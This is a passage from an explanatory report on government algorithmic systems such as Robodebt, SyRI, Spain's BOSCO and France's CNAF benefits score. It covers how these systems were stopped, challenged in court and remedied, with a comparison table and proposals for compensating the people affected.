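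Self-assessment can also cover every system, which no inspectorate can. The Dutch register has about 1,500 entries, so an inspectorate that examined ten a year this thoroughly would need about 150 years to cover them all. It will naturally choose the systems that already look dangerous, and agencies can guess which ones.

Inspectors could combine the two by rechecking a random sample of agencies' own assessments, as tax inspectors do with tax returns. If agencies completed 400 assessments and an inspectorate picked 5% of the systems each year, it would do 20 inspections a year, which is a lot but possible if most are shorter than the OxRec one. Each system would have about a 23% chance of being inspected within five years. Officials filling in the form would know that an inspector might later compare it with the code, so they would have a reason to check it against the code themselves first.

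## Stopping a system and compensating people

The Dutch inspectors found serious faults in the probation service's algorithm, but only the service could switch it off, and it did so seven months after their first warning. Other bodies can sometimes shut down a system against an agency's wishes. Stopping a system prevents new mistakes, but someone still has to find and compensate the people it has already harmed.

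### Who can switch a system off

The agency that deployed a system can stop it fastest because it needs nobody's permission. But the agency must have another way to do the work and a senior official willing to give up the promised savings. Amsterdam's caseworkers could take over from Smart Check the next day. Replacing OxRec was harder because Dutch probation officers had used it in their reports for years.

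A minister can overrule the agency but has to hear about the problem first, usually from the agency itself. In the Robodebt case, officials took five weeks to pass on the Solicitor-General's advice.

A regulator needs evidence that the agency has broken a law the regulator enforces, and collecting it can take years. The Dutch data protection authority published its findings on the childcare model more than three years after it received a tip.

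A court can rule on a system only if someone sues. That person has to know that the system exists, have a legal right to challenge it and keep the dispute alive until a judge rules. An agency can sometimes prevent a ruling by giving one claimant what she wants, as Human Services tried to do when it reduced Masterton's Robodebt debt to zero. The system's other targets are then no better off, and the next claimant must start a new case.

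A legislature needs a majority to act, and its members rarely examine a system before it becomes a scandal. But it can ban a practice as well as a particular piece of software. Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies would also apply to any system that replaces MiDAS. A legislature can also make a system lawful after a court has rejected it.

### The Dutch court and SyRI

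SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, let Dutch agencies combine their records to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. Two or more bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, would ask the social affairs ministry to run a project, usually in a poor neighbourhood. A separate foundation replaced people's names with codes, linked their records and ran a risk model. It then restored the identities of the people the model flagged, and ministry analysts reviewed their data before reporting them to the agencies.

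The legislation allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including people's debts, property, education and health insurance. In 2014 the Council of State, which advises on draft legislation, warned that it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out, but the government went ahead.

Civil rights groups sued in 2018, and a trade union federation joined them. They won in February 2020, when the Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) found a violation of Article 8, which protects private and family life. A state may interfere with someone's privacy only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. According to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands*, the judges found that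 the government's interests were not strong enough to justify the intrusion in this case.

The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the government could use new technology for it. They mainly objected that nobody could verify whether SyRI struck a fair balance. The government kept the model and its risk indicators secret because it feared that fraudsters would adapt. It didn't tell people that SyRI had processed their data, and no independent body approved each project beforehand. Even the judges couldn't establish whether SyRI followed simple rules or learned from data. Outsiders couldn't find out whether the model treated poor people or migrants as more suspicious. The American Society of International Law reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had told the court that SyRI threatened human rights "in particular for the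 poorest in society".

The claimants challenged the legislation instead of an individual decision, so they didn't need to find anyone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. That would have been hard, because most of the people it flagged didn't know they had been flagged. The court declared the legislation not binding, which removed the legal basis for every SyRI project, and the government did not appeal.

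Challenging a system in court works best when the system has its own law. The childcare benefits model had no law of its own for a court to strike down, and the SyRI ruling did not affect it. The court also left the government free to try again with better safeguards. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

### The Spanish court and BOSCO

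Spain gives poorer households a discount on their electricity bills. The energy ministry's software, BOSCO, checks whether applicants qualify. It applies fixed rules, so its code should match the regulation line by line, but configuration errors affected thousands of vulnerable people.

In 2018, Civio, a Spanish transparency group, asked for the source code of the software that decides who gets an electricity discount. The government refused, and two lower courts agreed with it. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) calls the government's intellectual property argument an excuse. Unlike a company that sells software, the ministry has no competitors to protect its code from. The government's other argument, that publishing the code could help attackers, is more serious, but it is a better reason for fixing or hiding a specific weakness than for hiding the eligibility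 rules.

In September 2025, Spain's supreme court, the Tribunal Supremo, weighed these interests in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* and ordered the government to provide the code. It held that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies, not just a principle that guides officials.

With the code, Civio could compare the software with the rules it should follow, as the Dutch inspectors did with OxRec. The code alone might reveal much less about a learned model, because bias can come from the data even when the training program is ordinary. Outsiders would also need the trained model and some test results.

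The ruling gave outsiders the means to look for mistakes in BOSCO, seven years after they first asked, but it did not switch the system off, correct its errors or pay anyone a missed discount. A household that wrongly lost the discount in 2018 still needed someone to find its application and recalculate the result.

### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores claimants to decide whose payments to check. Each month, its algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates more than 13 million scores, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (La Quadrature du Net, 2026). A low income, unemployment and disability benefits can all raise the score.

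In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the system. Their claim relies on data protection law and the ban on discrimination. According to Amnesty International's *France* (2024), the score discriminated against marginalised people from the outset. Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026, and the coalition wants the Conseil d'État to refer it to the EU's Court of Justice. A ruling there would guide courts in every member state, but the referral would probably delay the French decision by more than a year.

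In October 2025, the French ombudsman (the Défenseur des droits), which had no stake in the case, supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court. La Quadrature du Net, a litigant in the case, says an internal CNAF study it obtained from the same year acknowledged discriminatory effects.

CNAF says its ethics committee includes its own representatives, claimants' associations and outside experts. At a meeting in October 2025, members asked why the model looked for overpayments when mistakes can also leave claimants with too little. CNAF (2025) replied that claimants or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. If there were 1,000 mistakes of each kind, 100 underpayments and 600 overpayments would remain uncorrected. On those figures, looking for overpayments makes sense as a way to find uncorrected mistakes. But the search could still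 be unfair, and a family that is owed money may wait a long time for the correction.

The agency also told the committee that both its old and new models left out sensitive variables such as gender and nationality, which is evidence against direct discrimination. This doesn't answer the claim about disability benefits, because a model that raises the score of people who receive them can disadvantage disabled people without a variable named "disability".

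In January 2026, CNAF replaced the model it had used since 2018 and published the new one's source code. It presents the new model as more transparent. CNAF reports that its offices detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. That total covers all 29.2 million checks, so it doesn't show how much the score contributed.

The replacement complicates the lawsuit, because the old model was in use when CNAF made the decision the groups are challenging. The groups asked for its code on 28 January and were still waiting when La Quadrature du Net (2026) filed its next observations with the court. CNAF may have had good reasons for the change, which its committee had discussed months earlier, but replacing the model doesn't settle whether the old one treated people lawfully. After Sweden's social insurance agency stopped using its own model, the country's data protection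 authority closed its case without answering the same question.

The coalition expected a hearing in spring 2026. The case was still pending in February, and no later ruling is confirmed.

### Nine systems and how they ended

The table compares these three cases with six from earlier sections. The warnings come from officials or official advisory bodies. Where possible, the last column shows the time from the first dated warning to the end of the system.

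| System | Launch | First dated warning | Public exposure | End | What ended it | Known cost of repair | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2014 | December 2016 | November 2019 | Solicitor-General's advice during a lawsuit | A$1.33 billion in refunds and settlements, plus A$1.75 billion in cancelled debts | 5 years |
| Dutch childcare model | 2013 | March 2017, about group investigations | September 2018 | Nationality removed October 2018 | Unclear; regulator was investigating | €6.9 billion by end of 2025, for the whole scandal | 19 months to the removal of nationality |
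| MiDAS fraud decisions | October 2013 | Date unknown | 2015 | August 2015 | Agency, after staff warnings | $20 million settlement, plus refunds | Unknown |
| Rotterdam | 2017 | 2021 | 2021 | Late 2021 | City, after audit office's criticism | None known | Under 1 year |
| Amsterdam Smart Check | 2023, as a pilot | March 2022 | 2023 | November 2023 | City official, after pilot results | None known | 20 months |
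| Hurricane Score | February 2019 | None known | By 2024 | July 2026 | Homeland Security, without giving a reason | None known | Unknown |
| SyRI | 2014 | 2014 | 2014, in the legislation | February 2020 | Court ruling | None known | 5 to 6 years |
| BOSCO | 2017 | None known | By 2019 | Not ended by the ruling | Not applicable | None known | Not applicable |
| CNAF's 2018 model | 2018 | 2025 | 2023 | January 2026 | Agency replaced it | None known | About a year or less |

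In the two cases with the longest gaps, Robodebt and SyRI, lawyers or official advisers raised the problem before launch, and the government stopped only after someone took it to court. The other gaps are harder to compare. Most of Amsterdam's 20 months passed before the model affected any real applications, so the delay did much less harm than its length suggests. In the childcare case, Palmen's memo was about how the service treated a group of parents, and it might not have prompted anyone to examine the model.

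Harm can also continue long after an agency stops using a system. Michigan stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 but didn't agree to suspend collection until its settlement in 2017. In the meantime, people could still lose part of their wages because of fraud findings that the agency no longer trusted its software to make.

People may have been harmed even where the cost column lists "None known". For example, most of the investigations that Rotterdam's model prompted probably found nothing. Repair costs are a poor measure of the damage because they are low when a government decides not to look for victims.

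The table can't show how often self-supervision works, because people know about these systems through examinations by journalists, campaigners, courts or auditors, usually after something had gone wrong. Suppose agencies have 100 faulty systems. The table would list ten scandals if agencies quietly fixed 90 within a month and the other ten became scandals, but it would also list ten if agencies fixed none and outsiders discovered only ten.

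The gaps have a similar problem, since a fault that an agency corrects within a week rarely leads to a lawsuit. Amsterdam is a partial exception because it opened its records voluntarily, but it is unusually open, so its records can't show what the others do.

### Finding everyone affected

An agency can't repair a decision if it no longer knows how the decision was made. For each person, it needs to keep a record of the information entered into the system, the software version, the output and what officials did next. It should also keep a working copy of every model it replaces, so that people like the French claimants can still have the old model examined.

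Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, particularly if the system collected too much data, but deleting them all on the day the system ends would destroy the evidence. An agency could instead take the records out of daily use, let only auditors, courts and the people handling remedies open them, and delete them once the time for complaints and claims has passed.

The agency should keep people's replies as well as its own letters. Keeping both would have prevented much of the Dutch dispute over who qualified for compensation.

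### Reversing decisions without waiting for claims

Once an agency knows that a calculation was wrong, it should redo it for everyone. If Michigan had waited for people to appeal, most of its wrong fraud findings would have stood.

Repaying only people who file a claim also rewards the agency for its mistake. Suppose a benefits office wrongly collects €500 from each of 10,000 people. If 7% of them claim it back, the office repays €350,000 and keeps €4.65 million. If it has to repay everyone, it keeps nothing, and the people least able to deal with forms get their money as quickly as anyone else.

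Automatic repayment suits debts that depended on a faulty formula, but works less well for losses that differ from person to person, such as a lost home or business. For these, an agency can repay the money first and assess other losses later. The Dutch government instead tied a minimum payment of €30,000 to whether it recognised someone as a victim. That was generous, but it made the decision about who qualified much more important, and many parents waited years for that decision. The dispute over whether 20,000 of them should have qualified would be smaller if the first payment had been a refund of what the service took.

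The office that made the mistake has the records, so it has to help correct it, but it shouldn't make the final decision on who gets paid. An independent body with the power to overrule the office would protect people better than the Dutch advisory committee does, even if the office did most of the calculations.

### Consequences for people and agencies

Repaying victims doesn't necessarily penalize the officials responsible. Two former heads of Australia's Department of Human Services escaped penalties over Robodebt because they had already left the public service. If officials can avoid penalties under a code of conduct by resigning, the code deters the most senior ones least, because they can often afford to leave.

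Punishing individual officials makes sense when they lie to a minister or hide legal advice, but punishing them for an honest mistake in a formula would give the next official who finds one a reason not to record it. The law can protect staff who promptly report their own errors and punish those who conceal them.

An agency also needs a reason to change even when no single official is to blame. Fines do little if taxpayers pay them and the programme continues as before. A regulator could instead keep the system switched off until an outsider has checked the repair. The finance ministry could refuse to count recovered debts as savings until independent reviewers have checked a random sample. Under that rule, Robodebt's managers would have had to show that the debts were real before claiming the savings.
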